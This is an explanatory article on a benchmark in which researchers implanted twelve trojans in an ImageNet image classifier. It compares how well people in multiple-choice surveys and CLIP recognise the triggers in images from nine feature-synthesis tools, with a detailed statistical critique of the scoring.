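# Human and automated judging of whether synthesized images reveal a flaw in an image classifier

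## Implanted flaws, synthesized images and the judge's task

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Developers usually check a classifier against a test set, a collection of pictures whose correct labels they know. That check covers only the kinds of pictures in the set. If a classifier labels photographs that contain a fork as "cicada", but the test set has no forks, the flaw won't lower its score.

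Feature synthesis tools are meant to get round this limit by constructing images that push a classifier towards a chosen output, without needing examples of the flaw. The hope is that a viewer will see in the images what the classifier is wrongly reacting to. But the tool returns only pictures, often very odd ones, and a judge, which may be a person or a program, still has to look at them and conclude that forks are the problem. Researchers have compared two judges on the same images: people answering multiple-choice questions, and CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text or another image.

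*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how a synthesized picture can lead to a finding about a classifier. The researchers generated a patch, a small picture to paste into a larger one, that made a classifier classify bees as flies. The patch contained coloured circles, and they guessed that these caused the error. To test this, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier's output changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence.

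That patch was easy to read and the guess held up. Many synthesized images are much harder to read, and nobody knows in advance what flaws an ordinary classifier has. If two viewers find different causes in the same picture, only further experiments can settle which is right.

### Flaws with a known answer

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. A trojan is a deliberate flaw that makes the classifier return a particular wrong label, the target class, when a picture contains a particular feature, the trigger. Because the researchers knew every trigger, they could mark any interpretation of a tool's images right or wrong. A test set can expose a trojan only if the set already contains the trigger, and the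 same is true of the flaws that worry developers in practice.

The researchers implanted the trojans by altering or relabelling a small fraction of the training images and training the network for two more passes over the modified set. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

Casper and colleagues were testing human oversight, so they chose triggers that members of the public would easily recognise, whereas security researchers tend to worry most about triggers that people cannot see. Four of the trojans respond to a patch pasted anywhere in the image. A smiley-face emoji, for instance, made the classifier label 95.8% of held-out test images "bullfrog". Four others respond to style, which an algorithm changes by repainting the whole photograph in the colours and textures of another picture. Repainting in elephant skin produced the label "ice cream" every time.

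The last four are natural-feature flaws, triggered by an object already in the photograph. One of these triggers, a fork, makes the classifier label the image "cicada", but it worked on only 30.8% of images. Casper and colleagues suggest that these four may be the most realistic of the 12, because any network trained on ImageNet will learn associations with forks, normally with food. They are also by far the weakest, and even the most effective trigger, a donut, fails more often than it works.

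| Trigger | Type | Works on | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any image | Vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
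| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

Eight of these triggers are universal and work whatever else the picture shows. The other four are class-universal and work only on pictures of one source class. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan, but it should not change the label of a teapot. To train this restriction, the researchers paired every altered wallet with a picture from another class that had the same star and kept its correct label. They included class-universal trojans because some real failures come from a combination of features, neither of which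 would cause an error alone.

Training a network to contain a trojan tends to produce a strong association between trigger and label, so Casper and colleagues concede that finding a trojan may be much easier than real debugging. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a report on a later contest with the same network, calls the exercise a "basic sanity check". The test was also easier because each tool worked towards the correct target class, and where a trigger needed a particular source class, the tools that paste something into a picture used pictures of that class. An engineer with an unfamiliar classifier would not know to suspect the label "orangutan" or to try pictures of wallets.

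A tool that fails this easy test may still be useful, and Casper and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Twelve trojans cannot represent every kind of flaw, and the results may depend on how the researchers designed the multiple-choice questions.

### Nine ways of making the images

Most of the nine tools use the same procedure. The software measures how strongly the classifier (or a neuron inside it) responds to an image, works out which small changes would strengthen the response, makes them, and repeats. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows that, without constraints, this produces noise and fine meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly. Every tool therefore constrains the image somehow, and the constraint matters a great deal to a judge. A weak constraint leaves the images close to noise, while a strong one gives realistic pictures in which,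 as Olah and colleagues point out, it can be unclear what came from the classifier and what came from the constraint.

TABOR comes from computer security, where Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, designed it to recover the triggers of trojans. It searches for a mask M, which says where the trigger sits, and a pattern Δ, which gives its colours. For an original image x, the altered image is

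x′ = x · (1 − M) + Δ · M

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The search looks for the M and Δ that make the classifier return the target class, and it adds penalties for triggers that are very large or scattered. Guo and colleagues had simple shapes in the corner of an image in mind, so for the style trojans the 2023 study had to spread the mask over the whole picture.

Four of the nine tools use feature visualization, which adjusts an image until a chosen neuron responds strongly. They differ in which neuron they use and in how the software represents the image while adjusting it. The target-neuron versions use the output neuron for the target class. The inner-neuron versions use neurons one layer back. To choose them, Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in that layer in turn, measured how much the target class's score rose, and visualized the ten neurons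 with the largest average effect.

The Fourier parameterization represents the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine ripples, and adjusts the strength of each wave. It scales the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy. The alternative is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a tiny neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns a colour. Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, adjust the network's weights instead of the pixels themselves, which makes neighbouring pixels somewhat similar in colour. They compare the results to paintings made with light.

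Combining the two neurons with the two representations gives the four tools: target Fourier, target CPPN, inner Fourier and inner CPPN. In this network the "cicada" neuron responds to cicadas as well as forks, so optimising an image for the target neuron can produce a cicada instead of revealing the trojan. Tagade and Rumbelow had this problem with a related method in the 2024 contest. Casper, Yun and colleagues report that raising the class score tended to bring out the ordinary features of the class and hide the trojan.

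Adversarial patches come from research on attacks. Brown, Mané and colleagues (*Adversarial Patch*, 2017) optimised a small image that makes a classifier return a chosen class in almost any scene, wherever the patch is placed. When they put a printed sticker of the patch on a table, a classifier labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. To make patches for the trojan benchmark, Casper and colleagues started from random pixels, varied the background picture and the patch's position during optimisation, and penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

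Robust feature-level adversaries are also patches, but they are made with an image generator. The patch with the coloured circles was one. In the first version, the optimiser perturbs the generator's internal activations rather than the pixels. Because the generator has learned to produce realistic pictures, these changes tend to appear as shapes and objects. Each run yields one patch. In the second version, new in the 2023 study, the researchers retrain the generator for the attack. They can then produce any number of different patches, which look noticeably different from those made with the older method.

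The ninth tool, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), shows the judge natural photographs instead of synthetic images, so its outputs are visualizations only in a loose sense. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) introduced it in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* to find flaws that involve natural features, since these are what appear in real-world inputs. SNAFUE first makes feature-level patches and records how the classifier represents them internally. It then searches a large collection of natural images for ones the classifier represents similarly, and keeps those that fool it best.

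For every trojan, each tool produced 100 visualizations, and Casper and colleagues kept the ten with the best loss. The loss, which the tool minimises, combines the effect on the classifier with any penalties the tool imposes. It does not measure how easily a person can recognise an object such as a fork in the image, so quite possibly a more legible picture was among the 90 that no judge saw.

### CLIP as a judge

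Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors, lists of numbers of the same fixed length. Training uses batches of 32,768 pairs. It raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between each image and its own text, and lowers it between each image and the other texts in the batch. As a result, a photograph of a fork and the words "a fork" have vectors that point in similar directions in one shared space. Two images can be compared in the same way. A program can therefore use CLIP to judge a visualization by computing which of a set of candidate triggers, in words or pictures, is closest to it.

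### Resemblance, naming and effect

Casper and colleagues gave the same multiple-choice questions, with eight options each, to 1,000 people and to CLIP. The score from such a test is not a general measure of whether a tool works, because that involves three separate questions, and a set of images can do well on one and badly on another.

Multiple choice comes closest to measuring whether the images resemble the trigger, but it measures resemblance relative to the wrong options, called distractors. For example, a greenish smudge looks more like a green star than a red one. Casper and colleagues warn that resembling one option more than another is not strong evidence of resembling it at all. Chance level, the score of a judge who learns nothing from the images, is 12.5% if all eight options are equally attractive, which is not guaranteed.

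A harder test is to have viewers name the trigger without giving them any options. This is closer to the engineer's position, since a real classifier does not come with a list of eight possible triggers. A viewer who picks "fork" from a list might not have thought of it from the images alone. The 2024 contest set entrants this harder task, with four further triggers that the organisers had kept secret. Free answers are also harder to mark, because somebody must decide whether "cutlery" counts as "fork".

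Researchers can test whether an image makes the classifier fail without anyone viewing it, by pasting it into other pictures, running the classifier and counting the wrong labels. The count can disagree with what a judge sees, in either direction. When Guo and colleagues searched a traffic-sign classifier for its implanted trigger, they also found what they call incorrect triggers, some of which had almost no overlap with the real one but still fooled the classifier on some images. A judge who sees no sign of the implanted trigger in such a pattern is correct, even though the pattern exposes a weakness. Conversely, an image can be easy to interpret and still mislead. Casper and colleagues note that even when people can interpret a synthesized feature, only additional testing can establish whether the classifier responds to what they see or to some hidden pattern in the same pixels. For example,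 before the experiment with the traffic light, nobody could rule out that the coloured circles in the bee patch were incidental.

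## The survey of 1,000 people: choosing the trigger from eight options

Casper and colleagues ran ten online surveys, one for each of the nine tools and one that showed the images from all nine together. Each survey went to 100 people. Nobody could take more than one, because someone who had recognised a clownfish in one tool's images would have known what to look for in the next tool's. Any comparison between two tools is therefore also a comparison between two groups of people.

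The participants were online contractors. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Casper described them as English-speaking adults, many of whom do such work as a main or side job. They received no explanation of how the tools work. In the paper's example question, participants learn only that algorithms synthesized the pictures, and then read: "Which of the 8 images below do they remind you of?" A person can answer by judging resemblance, without knowing what a classifier is.

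Each question covered one trojan and showed ten visualizations from the tool with eight options, one of which was the trigger. (The combined survey used every tool's images, so at ten per tool each question had 90.) The options were pictures for the patch and style trojans and words for the four natural-feature trojans. This makes sense because the smiley emoji is one particular picture, whereas any fork can set off the fork trojan. But the format of the options could explain part of any difference in scores between patch triggers and natural-feature triggers.

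Every survey also included an attention check, a question with an unmistakable visualization. Casper and colleagues excluded the responses of anyone who got it wrong. People who click at random pull every score towards 12.5%, which makes good tools look worse and very bad ones look better. If the check had eight options like the other questions, it would catch seven out of eight random clickers. It seems to have worked in at least one group, where every participant answered the sandwich question correctly.

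The paper's main text gives 13 questions per survey, one for each trojan plus the attention check. Its appendix describes the questions in the same way but gives 12, which is probably a slip, since there were 12 trojans. The number of answers used for each score is less clear. The paper reports proportions "out of 100 subjects", but the researchers sent each survey to 100 people and then excluded some. Either they recruited replacements, which they do not mention, or some scores are based on fewer than 100 answers.

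### The fork question

For the fork trojan, the options were car, fork, oven, refrigerator, bowl, laptop, faucet and stapler. Casper and colleagues wanted the questions to be moderately difficult, so they picked distractors similar to the trigger in colour, meaning or both. Four of the distractors are kitchen items, and the other three were perhaps chosen for being grey or metallic. The options don't include a knife or spoon, so a viewer who sees cutlery of any kind will choose the fork.

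People found this question easy when they saw images from the more effective methods. Among those shown robust feature-level adversaries made by perturbing an image generator, 98% correctly chose "fork". The share was 90% for adversarial patches, 83% for target-neuron images made with a CPPN, 71% for SNAFUE (which shows natural photographs), and 1% for TABOR.

The other version of the robust feature-level adversaries, which retrains the generator, also got 1%, although it was one of the best tools overall. Casper told AXRP that the images had something like a pile of spaghetti in the middle, in front of a grey background with stripes like the tines of a fork. Participants answered "bowl". Casper thought he would have said "fork", because he knows from working with such images that networks often react strongly to stripes. He admitted that this was speculation, and he already knew the answer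 when he looked at the pictures again.

A score of 1% does not show that the images contain no trace of the trigger, because the score depends on what else was on the list. If the researchers had offered "bicycle" instead of "bowl", the people who saw spaghetti would have had to pick something else, and some of them might have chosen the fork, even though the tool's images would have been no more informative.

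The distractors were harder to rule out for some trojans than for others. The apple's were bush, bottle, lettuce, goat, berries, clouds and shoes, and the donut's were muffin, cake, baguette, cupcake, danish, pie and croissant. A viewer who makes out a vague round fruit can dismiss most of the apple's distractors, but making out a vague brown pastry eliminates hardly any of the donut's. When people saw the images from all nine tools, 94% recognised the apple and 45% the donut. The difference in distractors may account for a good part of that gap, so it is safer to compare two tools on the same question.

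### What people recognised

No single tool reached an average of 50% across the 12 trojans. The perturbed-generator adversaries came closest at 47%, and all nine tools together reached 49%. The table gives the average for each type of trigger, calculated from the individual scores that Casper and colleagues report.

| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
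| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Inner Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Target Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Inner CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Target CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level adversaries, perturbed generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level adversaries, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
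| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Casper also reports in his 2024 MIT thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, that on average no technique helped people identify trojans in more than half of the questions. But results varied widely by trigger. For every patch trigger and every natural-feature trigger, at least one tool led more than two thirds of its viewers to the right answer. The same tool could fail on another trigger. With Target CPPN images, 97% of people identified the smiley emoji and 1% identified the strawberry.

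The four tools with the best averages were the two kinds of feature-level adversary, SNAFUE and the target CPPN. The first three produce realistic images by using a trained image generator or actual photographs. They did particularly well on the natural-feature trojans (forks, apples, sandwiches and donuts), even though these affect the classifier least of the 12. People recognised the elephant-skin trojan, which works on every image, only 4% of the time in the combined survey. How strongly a trigger affects the classifier is evidently a poor predictor of how easily people will recognise it in a tool's output.

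SNAFUE did worse on patches, perhaps partly because it can only return pictures from its library. A library of natural photographs will contain plenty of apples but may contain nothing much like the green star that Casper and colleagues used. When they added the four patch triggers to the library, SNAFUE's ten results included the actual trigger for only two of the four trojans, so the library's contents cannot fully explain the worse performance.

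TABOR and the two Fourier tools did worst, and Casper and colleagues found no compelling evidence that any of them had worked. Images of inner neurons did no better than images of the target neuron when made with the Fourier method, and clearly worse when made with the CPPN. The researchers suggest that a network usually recognises a feature through several neurons together, and that pictures of ten separate neurons will include much that is unrelated to the trigger. Another possible reason is that the software failed to produce some of the inner-neuron images. These are plain grey in the paper's appendix and don't test the idea behind the tool.

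Showing all the images together gave the highest average, though Casper and colleagues note that its lead over the best single tool is not statistically significant. They take the result as support for using a varied toolbox. But the combined images did not beat the best single tool on any of the 12 questions. The retrained generator alone led 69% of people to the strawberry and 86% to the donut, while the combined images led 35% and 45%. The less helpful images seem to have distracted people from the helpful ones. The combination was more consistent, however. Its worst score on a patch or natural-feature trigger was 35%, whereas each tool alone scored 10% or lower on at least one of them. This gives an engineer who does not know which tool will work a good reason to use the combination. Using the best tool for each trojan would give an average of 72%, but that figure comes from picking the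 tools after seeing the results.

None of the nine tools generally worked for style triggers, and their average was 14%, barely above chance. Most of the tools that did well on other triggers make a patch, while a style trigger changes the whole image, which may be part of the problem. Style trojans were difficult again in the 2024 competition. In their report on it, Casper and colleagues leave open whether the tools fail to capture styles or crowd workers cannot interpret style triggers.

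CLIP answered the same questions and did worse than people overall. Casper and colleagues concluded that human trials were the better standard for now.

### How far a score must be from 12.5%

Each score is a proportion of a sample, and another 100 people would have given a somewhat different one. Suppose that a fraction p of all possible participants would choose the trigger after seeing a given set of images. Each answer is then right with probability p, and its variance is p(1 − p). For the proportion of right answers among n people who answer independently, the standard error is

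SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. With n = 100, this gives √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, the upper bound that Casper and colleagues state. If exclusions had left only 80 people, the bound would be 0.056, so the uncertainty about the number of answers makes little difference here.

If people guess blindly among eight equally attractive options, p is 0.125 and the standard error is √(0.125 × 0.875 / 100), or about 0.033. Their scores would lie between 6% and 19% about 97 times in 100. Blind guessing is therefore a poor explanation for a score of 20% or more, or of 5% or less.

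There are 108 scores, one for each of the nine tools on each of the 12 trojans. Of these, 48 are at least 20%, 34 are in the range expected from blind guessing, and 26 are 5% or lower. If all the answers had been blind guesses, only about one score should have been that low.

Those 26 scores matter as much as the high ones because they show that people who failed to see the trigger did not spread their answers evenly over the eight options. They favoured particular wrong answers, as when the spaghetti led them to choose the bowl. The images may have misled them, or the correct option may have been one that few people choose when they are unsure. In either case, 12.5% is a poor estimate of what an uninformed viewer would score on such a question.

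When two tools are compared on the same question, the standard error of the difference between their scores is at most √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. A gap of more than 14 percentage points is thus unlikely to be due to chance in who took which survey. Many gaps are far larger, such as the 97 points between the two kinds of feature-level adversary on the fork question. The averages over 12 trojans need more caution, because a different set of trojans could have changed them, and the standard error of a single score does not include that uncertainty.

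### How a failed tool can score well

A small standard error means that another 100 people would probably give similar answers, but it does not show that they would have the right reason for them. Casper and colleagues warn that multiple choice can make a tool appear to succeed when it has failed. Participants who saw useless images still had to choose an option, and the researchers suspect that their choices sometimes happened to favour the correct one.

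Their example is TABOR, whose images look essentially like random noise. Yet 45% of the people who saw them chose the right answer for jellybeans, 32% for elephant skin and 28% for jaguar. By the calculation above, all three scores are well above what blind guessing would give. TABOR also has the highest average of any tool on style triggers. Casper and colleagues think the noise may have looked more like the correct picture than like the other seven.

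This could easily happen. Suppose a tool returns only coloured static, and the trigger is a picture of jellybeans. Two of the distractors, gravel and confetti, are also speckled, while the other five are smooth objects such as a balloon. People who have to answer will look for something speckled. If 90 out of 100 people divide equally among the three speckled pictures, 30 will choose jellybeans.

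Each option can be given a number for how strongly it attracts people who see only static. Their expected score is the trigger's number divided by the sum of all eight, which is 12.5% when the numbers are equal. In the example, the trigger is one of three speckled pictures, and each of these attracts 15 times as many people as each of the five smooth ones. The expected score is therefore 15 / (3 × 15 + 5 × 1) = 30%. That is more than five standard errors above 12.5%, although nobody has learned anything about the classifier.

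If the balloon is instead the trigger and the jellybeans are a distractor, with the same images, the same eight options and the same behavior from participants, the score drops to 1/50, or 2%, even though the tool has failed equally in both cases.

The survey allows a rough check for this effect. Casper and colleagues regard TABOR and the two Fourier tools as failures, so the average score of these three on a question gives some idea of what people choose when the images are of little help. The next table compares that average with the best score on each question.

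| Trigger | Average of TABOR and the two Fourier tools | Best single tool |
|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | 9% | 97% (target CPPN) |
| Clownfish | 19% | 93% (perturbed generator) |
| Green star | 7% | 73% (target CPPN) |
| Strawberry | 20% | 69% (retrained generator) |
| Jaguar | 31% | 35% (target Fourier) |
| Elephant skin | 16% | 43% (retrained generator) |
| Jellybeans | 28% | 45% (TABOR) |
| Wood grain | 2% | 26% (perturbed generator) |
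| Fork | 6% | 98% (perturbed generator) |
| Apple | 6% | 97% (SNAFUE) |
| Sandwich | 11% | 100% (retrained generator) |
| Donut | 12% | 86% (retrained generator) |

The average ranges from 2% for wood grain to 31% for jaguar. This baseline is imperfect because the three tools do not produce pure static and may sometimes have captured a little of the trigger. The strawberry figure comes almost entirely from TABOR's 47%. Still, a single chance level of 12.5% clearly does not fit all 12 questions.

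On the jaguar question, the best tool scored barely above the average of the three failed tools, which include it, so there is no reason to think that anyone saw a jaguar. The wood grain score of 26% is only about twice the 12.5% expected by chance, but if uninformed viewers choose wood grain only 2% of the time, the perturbed-generator images may have shown some real trace of it. The same could be true of elephant skin and the retrained generator. These would be small successes, and the tools still generally failed on style triggers.

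The very high scores are much more reliable. The options for the fork trojan were the same in every survey, and people who saw TABOR or Fourier images seldom picked the fork, so the list of options cannot explain why 98% of another group picked it. The doubtful scores are mainly those of roughly 20% to 45%, which could come from either a weak resemblance to the trigger or a lucky set of distractors.

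Casper told AXRP that the survey results are "a probable floor", on average, because people who know the tools well should read their images better than untrained contractors do. When he informally quizzed a few colleagues on patch trojans, they typically got about two out of four, which is hardly a test but shows no sign of a large advantage. His argument about expertise is reasonable, but forced choice raises scores by showing people the trigger's name or picture and by giving credit for accidental resemblance. The scores may be a floor for what experts would achieve on the same questions, but not for what anyone would achieve without the eight options.

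### What an abstention option and a control would have added

Casper and colleagues could have offered a ninth answer, "I cannot tell". In the invented example, most of the people looking at static would presumably have chosen it, and the 30% would have been lower. The researchers could then have reported how many people chose the trigger and how many chose "I cannot tell" for each question. A score of 45% would suggest that those who answered had seen something if half the group abstained, but a lucky guess if nobody abstained and the other answers went to speckled pictures.

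An abstention option also has drawbacks. People differ in how sure they want to be before they answer. Paid contractors may avoid "I cannot tell" because it looks lazy, or choose it to finish sooner. Some would also abstain when they had a faint but correct impression, so the survey would lose information that a forced choice would capture.

A control group would have measured the baseline more directly. An eleventh survey could have shown another 100 people the same questions with uninformative images, such as static with the same colours and grain as TABOR's. Their answers would have given a baseline for each trojan to use instead of 12.5%. If 40% of them had chosen jellybeans, TABOR's 45% would be little evidence that its images helped. Static would not be a fair comparison for tools that produce recognisable objects, because it would attract people to different options than those tools'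 images do.

For those tools, the researchers could have run the same software, with the same target classes, on the classifier as it was before they implanted the trojans. This would also have tested whether ordinary features of the target class resemble the trigger, which static cannot test. For instance, the smiley emoji's target class is "bullfrog", and a distorted picture of a frog's face might remind some people of a smiley even in a network with no trojan. There is no evidence that this explains the 97% score, but the survey has no group of viewers that could rule it out.

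## CLIP answering the same eight-option questions

The surveys required about 12,000 answers, and a researcher who wants to know whether changing a tool has improved its images has to recruit and pay people again. Because human trials are costly, Casper and colleagues also gave the questions to CLIP, which can compare all 1,080 of the tools' images with their options in one short run. They published CLIP scores for each tool separately, but none for the combined images.

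### From similarity to a confidence score

Casper and colleagues used CLIP the way Radford and colleagues had used it to classify photographs. They computed the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for a visualization and its vector for each of the eight options. They then multiplied the similarities by a constant and applied the softmax function, which converts them into positive numbers that add up to one. The number for the correct option is CLIP's confidence score for that image.

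Let s₁ to s₈ be the similarities, s_c the similarity of the correct option and τ the constant. The confidence score is then

p_c = exp(τ s_c) / [exp(τ s₁) + exp(τ s₂) + … + exp(τ s₈)]

The paper refers to cosine "distances", but a large distance means two things are unlike, so the calculation must give higher values to more similar things. For seven of the nine tools, the reported score on a trojan is the average of p_c over the ten visualizations.

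The program used CLIP's image encoder for every visualization. It also used the image encoder for the options in the patch and style trojan questions, which were pictures, but used CLIP's text encoder for the options in the natural-feature trojan questions, which were words.

Suppose that a visualization has a similarity of 0.28 to the word "fork" and 0.25 to each of the seven distractors. These numbers are invented, and so is the constant of 100, although the CLIP models that OpenAI released use about that value. The fork's lead of 0.03 becomes 3 after the multiplication, and its share is

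e³ / (e³ + 7) ≈ 0.74

If the similarity to "fork" is 0.26 instead, the lead is 0.01 and the share is e / (e + 7), or about 0.28. CLIP would pick "fork" in both cases because it has the highest similarity.

Only the differences between the similarities matter. An image with a similarity of 0.18 to "fork" and 0.15 to everything else would also get 0.74, although it resembles a fork much less than the first image did. CLIP therefore made a forced choice, as the participants did. The program could have saved the similarities to show whether any option fitted, which the survey could not record.

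The constant may suit one kind of question better than the other. CLIP was trained to compare images with texts, and its training never directly adjusted the similarity between two images. If similarities between images are more spread out than those between images and texts, the same constant will produce extreme scores. With invented similarities of 0.70 for the picture of the trigger and 0.60 for each distractor, the confidence in the trigger is above 99.9%. If a single distractor rises to 0.80, that confidence falls to nearly zero. A low score on a patch or style question could therefore mean that one distractor was slightly too close.

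### Confidence and the proportion of correct answers

Casper and colleagues print the human and CLIP scores side by side, both on a scale from 0 to 1, but they measure different things. The human score is the share of people who chose the trigger, so someone who barely prefers it to another option counts as much as someone who is certain. The CLIP score is an average of confidences, so a weak preference for the trigger adds little to it.

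If ten images each had a similarity of 0.26 to the trigger and 0.25 to the distractors, CLIP would pick the trigger every time but score only 28%. If 100 people had the same faint preference and acted on it, they would score 100%. If another tool produced three images on which CLIP had 93% confidence in the trigger and seven on which it had none, the score would also be 28%, although CLIP would pick the trigger on only three of the ten images.

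The score also depends on the constant. Lowering it from 100 to 50 reduces the score for the first fork example from 74% to 39% without changing CLIP's choice. Reporting how often the trigger came first would avoid this problem. The researchers could also have asked people to divide 100 points among the eight options, which would have given a human score more comparable to CLIP's.

The standard error of at most 0.05 applies only to the human scores, because CLIP always gives the same answer to the same image and options, so there is no sample of judges. Treating the ten visualizations as a sample of what a tool might return gives a standard error of up to 0.5 / √10, or about 0.16, but this is a rough guide because the ten were not selected at random.

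### Ten images together or one at a time

A participant saw all ten visualizations at once and could look for what they had in common. If one picture suggested a handle and another suggested tines, the two together might suggest a fork. CLIP judged each image separately and the results were averaged afterwards, so it could not combine partial clues.

The loss could be large. If the program added up the similarities over the ten images with similarities of 0.26 and 0.25 before applying the softmax, the trigger's lead would be ten times as big and the confidence would exceed 99.9%. That would be too high, because ten images from one tool are not ten independent pieces of evidence and may share the same misleading texture. But the average of 28% is too low, because it is no higher than the confidence from a single image, even though all ten favor the trigger.

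For the two inner-neuron tools, each of the ten images shows a different neuron, so Casper and colleagues reported CLIP's confidence in the correct option for a single image instead of averaging over all ten. They used the image that CLIP "classified with the highest confidence", which could mean the image on which CLIP was most confident in any option or the one on which it was most confident in the correct option.

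A hypothetical set of ten images for the apple trojan shows how much the score depends on which image is chosen. CLIP gives the apple 60% on one image. On another, it gives lettuce 95% and the apple 1%. On each of the other eight, it gives the apple 5% and no option more than 50%. The average confidence in the apple is about 10%. Choosing the image with the highest confidence in any option gives a score of 1%, while choosing the one with the highest confidence in the apple gives 60%. The second method would give a tool ten chances to score well, and it requires knowing the correct answer. Either way, the scores of the inner-neuron tools are not comparable with CLIP's scores for the other seven tools, and people had to consider all ten images.

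### The result, and whether the scoring explains it

People did better than CLIP on 11 of the 12 triggers. The table shows averages over the nine tools, calculated from the scores Casper and colleagues report, and CLIP's highest score for any tool's images.

| Trigger | People, average | CLIP, average | CLIP, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | 39% | 5% | 15% |
| Clownfish | 47% | 39% | 90% |
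| Green star | 26% | 4% | 18% |
| Strawberry | 22% | 2% | 4% |
| Jaguar | 18% | 16% | 29% |
| Elephant skin | 14% | 8% | 22% |
| Jellybeans | 16% | 8% | 22% |
| Wood grain | 8% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Fork | 44% | 3% | 5% |
| Apple | 43% | 16% | 80% |
| Sandwich | 43% | 54% | 95% |
| Donut | 28% | 6% | 15% |
| All 12 | 29% | 13% | 95% |

CLIP's overall average of 13% is almost exactly the 12.5% it would get by assigning equal confidence to all eight options. More than half of its total comes from the clownfish and the sandwich. On the other ten triggers, its average confidence is 7%, compared with a human score of 26%.

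Since these averages compare confidence with choices, part of the gap could come from the scoring. The published numbers allow a fairer comparison, which treats the option with the highest reported confidence as CLIP's answer and the option chosen by the most people as theirs. A trigger with more than 50% must have been the answer, and one with less than 12.5% cannot have been, because the largest of eight shares that add up to 100% is at least 12.5%.

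By this rule, CLIP was right on between 10 and 30 of the 108 combinations of tool and trigger, and people were right on between 24 and 61. The ranges overlap a little, so the totals do not quite prove that people would still do better than CLIP.

The individual questions are more decisive. Pairing five triggers (the smiley emoji, green star, strawberry, fork and donut) with the nine tools gives 45 combinations. Most people chose the trigger in 12 of these, while CLIP can have been right in at most three. For the fork, most people were right with four of the tools and CLIP was wrong with all nine. Scoring CLIP by its choices instead of its confidence could not reverse that result.

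Casper and colleagues also found people more consistent than CLIP, which holds in the sense that people succeeded on more triggers. For each of the eight patch and natural-feature triggers, at least one tool led a majority of its viewers to the right answer, whereas CLIP's confidence in the right answer passed 50% only for the clownfish, the apple and the sandwich.

CLIP outscored people only on the sandwich question, and its scores there look suspicious. All nine are above 12.5%, and five are above 60%. More than 30% of people chose the sandwich for only three tools, so at least two of CLIP's five high scores must be for images in which few people saw one. Perhaps CLIP gives the word "sandwich" a slightly higher similarity than the distractors to almost any strange picture. If the word had a lead of just 0.03 on pure static, a constant of 100 would give it a score of 74%, which would contain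 no information about the trojan.

Such preferences are much easier to measure in CLIP than in people. Researchers could run the controls that the survey lacked through the same program, without recruiting new participants for each.

People's scores on the style triggers, however, are weak evidence that they are better judges, because some of their correct answers probably came from accidental resemblances, as with TABOR and the jellybeans. The smiley emoji and the fork are much stronger evidence, because few people chose them when the images were uninformative.

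The experiment supports the researchers' preference for human trials over CLIP when CLIP is used with this scoring procedure. It doesn't show how well CLIP would do if it could combine the ten images or if someone corrected its bias toward certain options. The researchers tested no other automated judge on these questions. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* describes a later contest based on the same benchmark, in which the organisers again relied on crowdworkers.

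### Why CLIP may misread these images

CLIP learned from pictures on the internet, few of which look like the output of a feature visualization tool, but this can explain at most part of its poor performance. Most people who saw SNAFUE's natural photographs for the fork trojan chose the fork, while CLIP's average confidence in the fork was at most 5% for every tool, including SNAFUE. If CLIP had been certain of the fork for even one of the ten photographs, its average would have been at least 10%.

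The photographs may have been hard for other reasons. SNAFUE works with pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels, so details such as the tines of a fork are easily lost. It also selects photographs by how the classifier represents them, so some may have contained only something with a fork's stripes or metallic shine. A person who saw ten of these together could arrive at the fork by elimination, while CLIP, given one at a time, might reasonably choose another metal object on the list.

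CLIP is known to struggle with fine distinctions, and many of the distractors required them. Researchers report on a George Washington University blog that, in a test with CUB, a collection of bird photographs, CLIP ranked the right species first for 52% of the pictures and among its top five for 83%. All seven distractors on the donut question were cakes, breads or pastries, so recognizing only the general type of food would produce a low confidence score. CLIP's highest score on that question was 15%.

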